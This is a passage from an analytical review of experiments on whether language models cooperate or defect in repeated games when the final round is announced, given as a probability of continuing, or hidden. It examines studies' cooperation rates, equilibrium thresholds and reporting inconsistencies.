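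The programs affected cooperation as early as round two. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in every first round but in only 71% of second rounds. By then it had seen its partner's first move, and the end of the game was still far off.

Affonso also measured how models responded to the partner's previous move, across all rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after the partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after the partner had defected. If it kept to those rates in round ten, and c is the share of partners who cooperated in round nine, its final-round cooperation rate would be

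0.928c + 0.045(1 − c).

This equals 56.9% when c is 0.59. Over the whole game, the partner had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, but that share could easily have been lower by round nine, since some of the programs retaliate or defect at random. So 57% is what one would expect from a model that nearly always cooperates with cooperators, nearly always defects against defectors, and ignores the ending.

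Two further results point the same way. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's frontier models cooperated in 100% of rounds with the program that always cooperates, and this includes round ten. The number of games in which Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated also hardly changed at the end, going from 40 of 72 in round nine to 41 of 72 in round ten. (A methodological note in the paper gives only seven games for each frontier model, but 56.9% cannot be a share of seven. The paper elsewhere lists 72 games for this model.)

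Affonso does not break down the final round by partner, so this account remains an inference. The data are public, so anyone could check the account by separating the games in which the partner cooperated in round nine from those in which it defected. If the account is right, the rate of cooperation in the final round should be above 90% in the first group and near zero in the second.

The prediction of zero cooperation in the last round also does not apply to every one of the ten games. In the commons dilemma, for example, two players share 100 units, and both get nothing if they take more than 70 in total. A player can therefore do better by taking less, even in the last round.

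### Cooperation as an end in itself

Claude Opus 4.6 almost never cooperated after a defection, so it does not value cooperation unconditionally. It might still value staying loyal to a partner who has cooperated, as the resilient cooperators in the experiment by Mao and colleagues apparently did.

A model that follows tit-for-tat out of habit would make the same moves, since that strategy ignores the round number. Affonso notes that the models' written reasoning refers to fairness and mutual benefit even in the final round, which supports the idea that they value cooperation. But a model can write about fairness when something else determined its move, and Affonso accepts that these models may not be inclined to apply backward induction to cooperation. Affonso also planned versions of the games that gave the models explicit goals but did not run them on a large scale, so it is unclear whether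 the Claude models would give up points to keep cooperating if they were told to earn as many as possible.

The announced ending is by far the most likely cause of the zeros. Averaging over partners cannot explain them, because an average of zero means that Gemini 3 Pro defected in the last round against every partner, including the program that always cooperates. In round nine it had cooperated in 33 of 61 games, the same rate as in round eight, so its cooperation was not already declining. Its partners also followed fixed rules that could not have made them all start defecting at once.

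Affonso compares this pattern to the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues. The language models' vocabulary fits this comparison, since "trust" and "reputation" are common through round nine and "defect" is more common in round ten. But a language model would make the same moves if it followed a simple rule such as "reciprocate until the last round, then defect", without considering what its partner believes about it.

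GPT-5 Nano's curve is the hardest to interpret. Its defection from round one could come from full backward induction, from treating every round as a single game, or from a habit of defecting. The model's writing mentions "equilibrium" about three times as often as that of Claude Opus 4.6, which is consistent with backward induction. But Affonso announced the length of every game, so the study can't show whether the model would start to cooperate in open-ended games, as an agent relying on backward induction might.

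### A decline that begins too early

A drop in cooperation between rounds nine and ten is easier to interpret than a gradual decline. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) found a gradual decline in a three-player public-goods game with ten announced rounds. In each round, every player either contributed 10 points to a shared pot or kept them. The pot was worth 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 times the contributions, and the players split it equally.

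With a multiplier of 2.0, a contribution of 10 points adds 20 to the pot, and each of the three players receives 6.67 of that. Contributing therefore leaves a player 3.33 points worse off than keeping the points, whatever the others do, but if all three contribute, each gains 10. As in the prisoner's dilemma, when the last round is known, the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute in any round.

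The players were copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o or Mistral Large. At first, 40% to 60% of them contributed, but the share fell as the game went on. By the last rounds, most groups had settled on not contributing, which Huynh and colleagues describe as convergence on defection. Contributions were higher with larger multipliers and fell faster with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones.

The decline may have nothing to do with the ending. In the Vietnamese games, much of it came in the first three rounds, when most of the game still lay ahead. The researchers had also assigned each player a cooperative or selfish personality, and the selfish players contributed almost nothing. Suppose a group has one selfish player and two cooperative players who contribute in round one, but afterwards only if everyone else contributed in the previous round. Both cooperative players would stop for good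 after round one, so contributions would fall from two-thirds to zero in a single round, even in a game with no end. If cooperation takes longer to break down in other groups, the average over all groups falls gradually.

To separate this from an effect of the ending, the researchers would have needed the same groups to play ten rounds without knowing the length. If contributions fell just as quickly, the announcement could not be responsible for the decline. It probably would be the cause if contributions matched at first and then diverged in the last few rounds. This test would have been easy to run because the sentence giving the total number of rounds is optional in the prompt template.

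Even with that comparison, the study would be small, since each model's average curve is based on six to ten runs. The direction of change also depended on the game. In the study's ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Claude 3.5 Haiku became more cooperative over time.

### Partial defection

In all of these games, a player must either cooperate or defect. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studies a game that also allows choices in between. Two copies of Google's Gemini Pro act as firms, and each decides how much to produce. A firm earns 15 minus the two firms' total output for every unit it sells, so each unit one firm adds lowers the price for both.

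If both firms produce 5 units, each earns 25 points and neither can gain by changing its quantity alone, so this is the Nash equilibrium. If both cut production to 3.75 units, each earns about 28.1, the most they can earn by acting together. But if one firm produces 3.75, the other earns the most by producing 5.625, which gives it about 31.6.

Each agent started by producing 5 units. One cut its production to 4 in round two, the other followed a round later, and by round five both were producing 3.75. Cooperation broke down in two steps near the end. In round nine, one agent raised its production to 4.5, less than the most profitable amount, which raised its earnings to 30.4 and lowered its partner's to 25.3. In the final round, production rose to 5.25, the best response to a partner producing 4.5.

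Yao and colleagues convert these quantities into the weight that an agent appears to give its partner's earnings relative to its own. The weight was 1 in round five, 0.6 in round nine and 0 in the final round. They propose a formula in which the weight shrinks in proportion to the rounds remaining. Over ten rounds, the formula gives a weight of at most 0.6 in round five and 0.2 in round nine, well below the measured values. In their data, cooperation lasts longer than the formula implies and then drops faster.

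The defection in round nine is notable because Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 showed no comparable change before round ten in the games with two choices. An agent that starts to defect one round early may be anticipating its partner's last move, as in the second step of backward induction. A small defection may also be more attractive than a full one, which is the only kind possible in a game with two choices.

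The evidence comes from a few runs of one model family, and the instructions may have shaped it. In a companion game about sharing a network's capacity, the prompt described how both sides would gain by cooperating and advised punishing exploitation in the next round, which is impossible after the last round. Yao and colleagues also report that when the prompt left out the number of rounds, the agents wavered between short-term and long-term play, and that how they did so depended heavily on the model. They give no figures for this, so it cannot be used as a baseline for the change in rounds nine and ten.

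## Language models told only the chance of another round

When a game stops at random, the prompt gives the model the probability of another round, δ, instead of the last round. The value of cooperating depends on δ. A model that works out this value should change its play when δ changes, but not when a prompt expresses the same δ in different words. A model that merely associates talk of future rounds with cooperation should change its play with the wording but not with δ.

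### One round, described in two ways

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* repeats Dal Bó's experiment with six language models in place of students. As in the original, half of the sessions use δ = 0, 0.5 or 0.75, and the other half use one, two or four announced rounds. Players play a single game both when δ = 0 and when one round is announced. Dal Bó's students treated these two cases alike, but the models cooperated 33% of the time at δ = 0 and 16% of the time with one announced round.

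The table gives each model's cooperation rate over all rounds, in percent.

| Model | One round | Two rounds | Four rounds | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.9 | 37.5 | 46.9 | 31.2 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 21.1 | 3.1 | 22.7 | 13.5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 30.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| o1 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
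| Claude 3.7 | 25.0 | 37.5 | 40.6 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 65.9 |

The two Claude models account for nearly all of the gap between the one-round conditions. The design implies 32 decisions per model in each condition. Claude 3.5 cooperated in 12 of them when the prompt announced one round and in all 32 at δ = 0, while Claude 3.7 cooperated in 8 and 20, respectively. The other four models together cooperated in 11 and 12 of 128 decisions. Zheng, Zhou and Wang suggest that language about the future may have too much influence on language models in general, but their figures support this only for the Claude models.

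The change in Claude 3.5 is too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences, such as GPT-4o's 7 against 10, could easily be. Each condition also used only one script, so its 32 answers show how a model responds to that particular text. Another description of the same rule might have produced a different rate, and collecting more decisions with the same script would not fix this weakness.

Claude 3.5 cooperated every time at δ = 0, where no second round could follow, but only 30.5% of the time in games with four announced rounds. The published script, which is for δ = 0.75, closely follows Dal Bó's instructions and even tells the model that it is a UCLA undergraduate. It describes the roll of a four-sided die after each round and repeats several times that the pair will interact until a 4 appears. If the script for δ = 0 kept most of this language, Claude 3.5 may have responded to the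 repeated mentions of interaction and overlooked the odds. It may also have misunderstood the rule. Neither explanation involves calculating the value of future rounds.

### When δ crosses the threshold

With the payoffs in this experiment, grim trigger can sustain cooperation once δ reaches 0.54, and cooperation becomes risk dominant at 0.67. Raising δ from 0.5 to 0.75 crosses both thresholds. Dal Bó's students cooperated more at the higher δ, but the models' average cooperation rate fell slightly, from 38.4% to 37.8%.

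This average could hide a response to δ. Games last longer at δ = 0.75, so a model that retaliates would have had more rounds to do so against o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which defected almost every time. Retaliation could explain why GPT-4o's cooperation fell from 48% to 37%, even if it cooperated more often in round one. Separate figures for round one would show whether it did, but the published tables pool all the rounds.

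Retaliation cannot explain the results for Claude 3.5, which already cooperated in every round at δ = 0.5 and so could not cooperate more. The near-constant defection of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 is consistent with the theory but is weak evidence for it, because a model that ignored δ and always defected would produce the same results. Like those two models, Claude 3.7 reasoned at length before answering, but its cooperation still more than doubled when the description of the single round changed.

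### Gemini turns to defection

The tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* include a more extreme change in δ. Each tournament began with 24 players: two copies of each of ten fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, and two copies of each of two language models. There were five phases. In each phase, every player played every other, and strategies that scored well received more copies in the next. The prompt gave the payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), the chance that the match would end after each round, and the moves so far. It instructed the model to maximize its total score and to give its reasons before choosing a move.

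Payne and Alloui-Cros ran three such tournaments with the newer pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, varying only the chance of ending.

| Chance of ending | δ | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Grim trigger can sustain cooperation when the chance of another round (δ) is 0.9 or 0.75, but not when it is 0.25. Gemini almost completely stopped cooperating when δ fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Each tournament ran only once, and the mix of partners changed as some strategies spread. But at δ = 0.25, about three-quarters of all moves are first moves, which players make before seeing what their partner does. The announced odds are therefore by far the most likely cause of Gemini's defection.

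GPT-4o mini appears to have cooperated more as another round became less likely, which is the opposite of what theory recommends. But it may not have changed its approach. In the longer games, it defected more than 80% of the time after a partner exploited it. Games at δ = 0.25 seldom reached a second round, so it had few chances to retaliate, and its cooperation rate would have risen even if it always opened in the same way. It was still just as exploitable, and no copies of it were left by the third phase. The tournament ended with 16 copies of Gemini and 8 of a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting.

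Payne and Alloui-Cros also examined the reasons that the models gave. Two other language models read a tenth of them and recorded whether each one referred to the length of the game or the chance of its ending. Where the two readers agreed, they found such references in 65% of the reasons from Google's models at a 10% chance of ending, 55% at 25% and 99% at 75%. For OpenAI's models the figures were 58%, 43% and 30%, though the last is only three reasons out of ten. (The paper also gives overall rates of 94% for Google's models and 76% for OpenAI's. These do not match its counts by tournament, which add up to 70% and 58%.)

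The link between mentioning the horizon and cooperating varied by tournament. At a 25% chance of ending, Google's models cooperated in 62.5% of cases when their reasons mentioned the horizon and 81.6% when they did not. At 10%, the two rates were almost the same. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that this reasoning helps to determine the move. The pattern fits that view, but a model could bring up the horizon to justify a defection it would have chosen anyway.

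A model can mention the odds without using them to decide. In one of its explanations, GPT-4o mini cited the 75% chance that the game would end, then chose to cooperate because "this could foster trust and potentially lead to more cooperative rounds".

### Four probabilities in the same sentence

The tournaments changed the partners as well as the odds of another round, but Pal and colleagues used no partners. They described a situation, such as the first round or a round after mutual defection, and asked each of five models 50 times for a single move. Their prompt already said that the interaction would last several rounds. For this experiment they added one sentence giving the probability that it would end after each round, which was 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 (δ = 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5).

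The table shows how many of the 50 answers were cooperative at the highest and lowest δ. Nearly all the answers were cooperative after mutual cooperation, but none were cooperative after a partner had exploited the model.

| Model | Round one, δ = 0.99 → 0.5 | After exploiting the partner | After mutual defection | Where its strategy is a Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 → 50 | 50 → 50 | 50 → 50 | At none of the four values |
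| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 → 10 | 3 → 0 | 24 → 6 | At none of the four values |
| GPT-4o | 50 → 50 | 0 → 0 | 17 → 13 | At 0.99, 0.9 and 0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 50 → 49 | 43 → 9 | 50 → 32 | At none of the four values |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 → 50 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | At all four values |

Gemini adjusted the most, with its cooperative answers in round one dropping from 49 to 45, 30 and then 10 as δ fell. A second table in the paper gives different counts for some of Gemini's and GPT-4o's answers, including 23 instead of 10 for Gemini in round one at δ = 0.5, but Gemini's cooperation falls in both tables. GPT-5 kept cooperating in round one and became less forgiving later. GPT-4o's cooperation after mutual defection rose and fell without following δ. Claude gave identical answers at all four values of δ, and Llama's were almost identical.

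Steady cooperation in round one is not necessarily a mistake, because grim trigger can sustain cooperation whenever δ is at least 0.5, which includes every value the researchers tried. A lower δ does require more trust in the partner. If the partner plays either grim trigger or always defect, cooperating is the better choice when the probability of grim trigger is above 0.5% at δ = 0.99, 6% at 0.9 and 14% at 0.8. At 0.5, cooperating is only as good as defecting, even if the partner is certain to play grim trigger. Gemini's gradual retreat makes sense for a player with doubts about its partner. The other four models cooperated in round one almost every time even at δ = 0.5, where cooperating has no advantage.

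A lower δ, such as 0.25, would have been a harder test of these models, because at that value no equilibrium has both players cooperating in every round. The closest comparison is the single game, in which Claude and GPT-4o always defected when the prompt ruled out further interaction. So both models respond to whether more rounds are possible, but the experiment does not show that they respond to how many rounds to expect.

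### Playing an equilibrium without calculating it

Llama played an equilibrium strategy at all four probabilities even though its play did not depend on them, while Gemini and GPT-5 adjusted sensibly to the probability but never played an equilibrium strategy. Llama's strategy was essentially grim trigger, and a model that always plays grim trigger will pass the test at these four values without using the probability. GPT-4o also played something close to grim trigger, but it sometimes cooperated after mutual defection. At δ = 0.5, grim trigger's punishment is only just enough to deter defection, so even occasional forgiveness makes defection profitable.

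Claude's strategy, which Pal and colleagues call Forgiver, cooperates except immediately after a partner exploits it. A partner who always defects earns 5, then 1, then 5, because Claude defects once and then cooperates again. That averages 3 points a round, the same as mutual cooperation, but the 5 comes first. The defector expects about 301 points against 300 for cooperating at δ = 0.99, and 7.3 against 6 at δ = 0.5. The relative gain from exploiting Claude's strategy therefore grows much larger as δ falls, and Claude did not adjust its play to compensate.

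Pal and colleagues measured how far each strategy was from equilibrium by testing it against a million random opponents that remember only the previous round. The share of opponents that did better against Claude's strategy than that strategy does against itself rose from 2% at δ = 0.99 to 100% at 0.5. For Gemini's strategies, the share stayed below 0.1% at the three higher values of δ and reached 5% at 0.5. Gemini's strategies were close to equilibrium but did not meet the exact definition.

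The strongest sign that some of these models react to wording is how their behavior differed from that under the original prompt, which mentioned several rounds but gave no probability. Under that prompt, Llama cooperated in 28 of 50 cases after mutual defection and in 49 of 50 after exploiting its partner. Adding a sentence that gave a 1% chance of the game ending after each round reduced both counts to zero. A game with that rule lasts 100 rounds on average, so the sentence gave Llama little reason to be less forgiving. Raising the chance of ending to 50% had no further effect. GPT-4o instead became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned a probability.

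GPT-4 reacted differently again. As Pal and colleagues point out, Akata and colleagues found that it defected in every round when told the probability that the game would end, even if that probability was very small. Different models thus have different associations with the same kind of sentence, so it is risky to attribute the effect of random termination to δ after testing only one model.

### Sensitive to the horizon but not to the round

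A model could also recognize that a game is open-ended without using information about where it is in the game. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, looked for this in Qwen 2.5, a family of open models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Copies of a model played ten rounds of a public-goods game in groups of four. Each round, every player had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. A player therefore lost 0.6 tokens for each one contributed, while the group as a whole gained 0.6.

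The largest instruction-tuned model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt gave the chance of another round than when it gave a fixed game length. Smaller models and models without instruction tuning did not respond to the difference.

Even the largest model did not use the round number. When the prompt made it explicit that a round was the last, the model contributed its usual amount at four of the five randomness settings, and Teo treats the exception as noise. People playing the same game reduce their contributions by about 0.9 tokens a round, whereas Qwen's contributions mostly stayed level or rose. Teo concludes that the model retrieves a level of cooperation it associates with the type of game and then keeps to it.

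The experiment compared kinds of horizon but did not vary the probability of another round, so it does not show whether the size of δ mattered within the open-ended game. Not all language models fail to react to the last round. Gemini 3 Pro defected in every final round in Affonso's study, and Teo accepts that more capable models may be able to reason backward from the end.

### The same horizon with different incentives

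The opposite approach keeps the description of the future the same and changes whether cooperating benefits the player. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this with a donation game. In each round, one player can accept a loss to give another a larger benefit. No two players meet twice, so the recipient cannot return the favor. In some games, the recipient publishes a comment on what the donor did, which later partners can read. The researchers call this gossip.

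If the game has no end and nobody else learns what a donor did, donating brings no future reward, so constant defection is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. With gossip, players can agree to help only those who have never refused to help. Players alternate between giving and receiving, so a donor bears the cost of helping in one round and can expect the benefit in the next. Cooperation is then an equilibrium if the discount factor, the weight on a reward one round later, is at least the cost divided by the benefit. In a game with a known end, backward induction rules out cooperation with or without gossip.

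The prompt told each model to be self-interested and farsighted, stated whether the horizon was finite or infinite, and gave a discount factor of 0.99. Four of the eight models were reasoning models and four were ordinary chat models. With an infinite horizon and no gossip, all four reasoning models refused every donation, so being told the horizon was infinite was evidently not enough to make them cooperate. With gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode donated every time, o4-mini 98% of the time, Kimi K2 73% and Qwen3 69%.

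The no-gossip result contrasts strongly with Claude 3.5's cooperation at δ = 0, but gossip also adds a warning to the prompt that later players will see the comment and may treat the donor differently because of it. Perhaps the models responded to that warning instead of working out its consequences. The finite-horizon games are some evidence against this for the reasoning models, which mostly refused to donate even though the prompt included the same warning. These models cooperated extensively only when the game had both gossip and no end, the only combination where the theory allows it. Some chat models, however, donated often in the finite games with gossip.

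Zhu and colleagues then varied the discount factor in the prompt. Cooperation generally rose with it, especially among the reasoning models, which mentioned the number in their written reflections when weighing later rewards. This is the best evidence in these studies that a stated discount factor can influence a model's choices, but the models played under a single description of the rules, and each result averages only five runs. Some versions of the prompt also told the models to use backward induction in finite games and gave them a different test for infinite ones. Zhu and colleagues found that this help mattered for some weaker models but was not the main source of cooperation.

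### Calculation or association

Some models react to the wording of the prompt. Claude 3.5 cooperated every time when the chance of another round was zero (δ = 0), but only 37.5% of the time when the prompt announced one round. Llama became unforgiving as soon as a prompt mentioned a 1% chance of ending. Other models make some use of the stated probability. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating when the chance of ending reached 75%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 adjusted their cooperation gradually.

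A model can respond to the stated chance of another round without calculating the value of future rounds. If a game has a 75% chance of ending after each round, it is likely to be short, whatever the payoffs. A model that calculates would also consider the payoffs. If the payoff for defecting on a cooperator were 4 instead of 5, the lowest δ at which grim trigger can sustain cooperation would fall from 0.5 to one-third. At δ = 0.4, such a model might therefore defect when the payoff is 5 and cooperate when it is 4. Pal and colleagues also varied the payoffs, but only in games without a stated probability.

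A sentence about the future can also change how a model plays, even when the game stays the same. In SODE, a study from May 2026, a one-sentence reminder of the long run raised one reasoning model's discrimination between partners from 0.53 to 0.80. The reminder may have prompted reasoning that the model could already do, or it may have acted as one more cue, and the higher score is consistent with both.

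Current evidence suggests that many chat models respond mainly to the kind of future a prompt describes. Several reasoning models also respond to how long that future is likely to be, though nobody has yet shown that they weigh it correctly against the payoffs.

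## Hidden endings and what an agent infers about them

If a prompt gives neither the number of rounds nor the chance of another one, the agent still has to act on some belief about when the game will end. An agent that expects many more rounds has a reason to maintain cooperation that it would lack if it suspected the game was about to stop. The experimenter may have fixed the game at 15 rounds while the agent plays as if each round had a 5% chance of being the last. Whether the agent's choices make sense then depends on the 5% chance it assumes rather than the 15 rounds the experimenter set.

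### A random ending with a known maximum

Suppose the players know that the game will end after some round from 7 to 15, and that all nine endings are equally likely. If they reach round 7, there is a 1/9 chance that it is the last. If they reach round 12, only four possible endings remain, so the chance is 1/4.

| Round reached | Chance that it is the last | Expected number of later rounds |
|---|---|---|
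| 7 | 1/9 | 4 |
| 10 | 1/6 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 1/4 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The chance of another round stays at or above 0.5 through round 14. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger can sustain cooperation in a game that stops at random if the chance of another round is constant and at least 0.5. Here the chance changes, so the threshold does not show that cooperation is safe through round 14. Players in that round can expect only half a further round on average, compared with one if the chance stayed at 0.5.

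The known maximum removes cooperation from every round, because backward induction can start from round 15. Only one game in nine gets that far, but the induction works as long as both players know what they would do there.

The maximum also has to be common knowledge, as it was in *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments* (Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues, 2019). The 384 students in Jena knew that each game would last between 7 and 17 rounds, and they could ask to learn the exact number. About 22% preferred not to know.

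When both players knew the length, cooperation fell from 38% in the second-to-last round to 14% in the last. When neither knew, it fell only from 33% to 30%. Theory predicts constant defection in both cases, because players knew the game would last at most 17 rounds, but these people did not reason backward from that limit. Hiding the length did not raise cooperation overall. Uninformed pairs cooperated more than informed pairs in round one and less after round four, although the later gap was not statistically significant. Bruttel and colleagues suggest that uninformed players became anxious about being exploited in a last round they could not predict. There were few uninformed pairs, and people who choose not to know the length may already be more trusting, so the comparison is only suggestive.

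### A benchmark for the wrong game

The 7-to-15 example comes from the first version of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's paper, *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, which described the game that way although the models had actually played 15 rounds with the length hidden from them. That version reported that cooperation started at 88% and settled near 70% by rounds nine and ten. It treated this departure from constant defection as evidence about whether models track a partner's willingness to cooperate.

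Without that benchmark, the cooperation needs no special explanation. It could be part of an equilibrium or a habit. The correction removes the reason for saying that the models played irrationally, but it does not show that they played rationally, because the study did not measure what they believed about the end.

The corrected version also found a problem with the decline in cooperation. When a model returned an empty answer, the program recorded a defection.

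| Rounds | Cooperation as recorded | Cooperation in actual answers | Empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 89.7% | 94.5% | 5.1% |
| 5–6 | 82.0% | 93.8% | 12.6% |
| 9–10 | 76.1% | 89.4% | 14.9% |
| 11–15 | 76.0% | 89.5% | 15.1% |

The growing number of empty answers accounts for about two-thirds of the recorded decline. Some of the rest may be retaliation, since a model whose partner returned an empty answer would presumably have seen a defection. The first version also described Kimi K2 as the only model that played this game strategically, but the program had supplied 78% of Kimi K2's moves.

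The models' actual answers were about as cooperative in rounds 11 to 15 as in rounds 9 and 10. If every model had defected in round 15 alone, the average for rounds 11 to 15 would have dropped by about 18 points. The models therefore did not collectively guess that round 15 was the last, which is unsurprising because nothing in the prompt pointed to it.

### Ten periods that only the experimenter knows about

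In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) deliberately hid the length of a security game from the agents playing it. In each period, two agents each choose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. An agent does best by attacking while the other does nothing. Mutual peace is second best, mutual attack is third, and being attacked while doing nothing is worst. Every game stops after ten periods if nobody attacks. The baseline prompt describes "an unknown number of periods" and gives the number of the current one, while the prompt in another version states that there are exactly ten.

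Researchers often hide the horizon this way. Here it allows a clean comparison because both versions have the same stopping rule and differ only in the agents' information. The table shows how many of each model's 20 games ended in an attack, with baseline counts calculated from the rates Chupilkin reports.

| Model | Unknown number of periods | Exactly ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 | 20 |
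| Gemini | 18 | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 15 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 20 |

When the end was known, attacks rose from 65% of games in the baseline to 100%, and Sonnet accounted for 20 of the 28 additional attacks. Sixty of the 80 games with a known end finished in period one, and only one finished in period ten, the last period. Some agents wrote out the full backward induction, but such reasoning made up only 27% of the explanations in these games, compared with 1% in the baseline.

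The baseline is harder to interpret because the agents did not know how many periods there would be and were not asked how many they expected. GPT-5 may have attacked because it expected a short game, or because it wanted to rule out the worst outcome however long the game lasted. It gave the second reason in one of its explanations.

Even if we knew what GPT-5 believed about the ending, we could not tell whether attacking was a mistake, because the prompt ranks the outcomes without giving them points. Suppose attacking a peaceful partner earns 5 points once and nothing afterward, while peace earns 3 points a period. Keeping the peace with a partner who stays peaceful is then worthwhile if the chance of another period is at least 0.4. If peace earns 4.5 points instead, the ranking is the same but the threshold falls to 0.1.

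### When knowing the length seems to help

One study suggests the opposite. In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) built a software framework for running games between language models and used it to test Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in five languages. The researchers gave the number of rounds in only some prompts and assigned each agent a cooperative or selfish personality.

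Buscemi and colleagues scored the games in penalties, so lower scores were better. In the standard version, each player received 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the partner 10. They report that penalties fell when agents knew the length of the game, particularly in pairs with at least one cooperative agent. They conclude that knowing the length promoted cooperation in those pairs but made no difference when both agents were selfish.

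The paper is inconsistent about this result. The same passage states that penalties in English were generally lower when the length was unknown, particularly for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A few sentences later, it says the same two models showed large reductions when the length was known, especially in English. The main chart is also labeled as comparing agents who knew their partner's personality with agents who did not, although agents were never told this in any game. The design has 18 games per model, which matches three payoff sets, three personality pairings and two length conditions. The chart therefore probably compares known and unknown lengths under the wrong label, and a similar mix-up could have reversed the direction of the effect in the text.

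Penalties are also an imperfect measure of cooperation. In the version with harsher payoffs, each player receives a penalty of 5 if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the other player receives 10. The pair's total is 10 in both cases, so the average penalty is the same whether the agents cooperate for ten rounds or one exploits the other for ten rounds.

A ten-round total also doesn't show when agents defect. Under the standard payoffs, two agents who cooperate until a final round of mutual defection receive 24 each, only 4 more than if they had cooperated throughout. If knowing the length led agents to cooperate more in the early rounds, the total could fall even if they all defected in the last round. The paper plots choices round by round, but it averages them over games with known and unknown lengths.

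If the effect is real, the most plausible explanation is that agents without an announced length expected a shorter game. For an agent that thinks its partner will play either grim trigger or always defect, cooperation under the standard payoffs is worth trying in a ten-round game if the chance of grim trigger is above about 11%, but in a two-round game only if it is above 67%. Announcing ten rounds would then encourage cooperation by leading agents to expect a longer game, even though it also reveals the last round. An agent that expected two rounds would discover its mistake in round three, so on this account the gap should be widest at the start and then shrink.

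Buscemi and colleagues instead suggest that uncertainty discourages cooperation while a known length lets agents plan. This is similar to the anxiety explanation that Bruttel and colleagues proposed for people, and it predicts that the gap in cooperation will persist or grow as the game goes on. Round-by-round cooperation rates for each condition could tell these explanations apart. The assigned personalities may matter too, since an agent told to be cooperative might treat "ten rounds" as a commitment to a partner and ignore the incentive to defect at the end.

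The security game gave the opposite result, but it used newer models without assigned personalities, and its agents could not retaliate after an attack. Together, the two studies show that announcing a game's length can change an agent's beliefs both about when the game will end and about whether it will continue until then.

### Clues to a hidden ending

Even when the experimenter hides the length, an agent may find clues to it. The evidence on whether language models use them is thin.

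A round counter may be a clue to the ending. It shows only how many rounds have passed, but an agent that expects ten rounds can use it to tell when the tenth has arrived. Removing the counter may not help if the prompt includes the full history, because a model can count the moves. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) asked three older models questions about 100-round games, including which round they were in. The models answered most types of question with 80% to 100% accuracy. But with an earlier prompt that lacked running totals, Llama 2 did much worse on questions that required adding up past moves or points, so a weaker model might lose count. Whether the counter affects cooperation is conjecture, because Chupilkin always showed the current round number, as did Pechon-Elkins and Chun, and their results can't isolate its effect.

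Round numbers such as 10 and 100 are another possible clue, because experimenters often choose them. In a three-agent version of the security game, also with a hidden length, Sonnet wrote in its reasoning that period ten was a "natural focal point" for defecting together, though this was not a controlled test. Two of the 17 three-agent games that reached period ten ended in an attack in that period, compared with a total of four attacks in periods three to nine across all the three-agent games.

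The two-agent games provide stronger evidence against the idea. Of the 74 games with a hidden length that reached period ten, including some in which the agents could exchange messages, none ended in an attack. None of the five models that Pal and colleagues tested defected in round ten when the prompt gave the length as "at least 10 rounds". People sometimes defect when they guess that a game is about to stop, but these models rarely treated ten as the end unless they were told it was. It is not known whether they would react to round 100.

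The wording of the instructions can also suggest a length. "Several rounds" sounds like fewer than ten, while Fontana and colleagues' instruction to earn as many points as possible "in the long run" suggests many more. The experiments with stated probabilities show that small changes in such wording can alter a model's play, but not what length a model infers from each phrase, so any claim about that is conjecture too.

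Finally, a model's training text may have described similar experiments. Buscemi and colleagues disguised the prisoner's dilemma as a story about plane-crash survivors deciding whether to hunt together, with starvation in place of numerical penalties. Cooperation remained high, and when asked, the models correctly identified the story as a prisoner's dilemma. A model that recognizes the game without its usual name or numbers might also recall that such experiments often last ten rounds and plan accordingly. This is conjecture, however, because the test covered only the type of game and not its expected length.

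## Discount factors and episode limits in trained agents

A language model can read about the length of a game in its prompt, but an agent that learns by trial and error may get no such description. The future rewards it learns to consider depend on two settings chosen by the developer. The discount factor sets how much later rewards count, and the episode limit sets when one game stops and another starts. Either setting can determine whether the agent learns to cooperate.

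### How a discount factor sets a horizon

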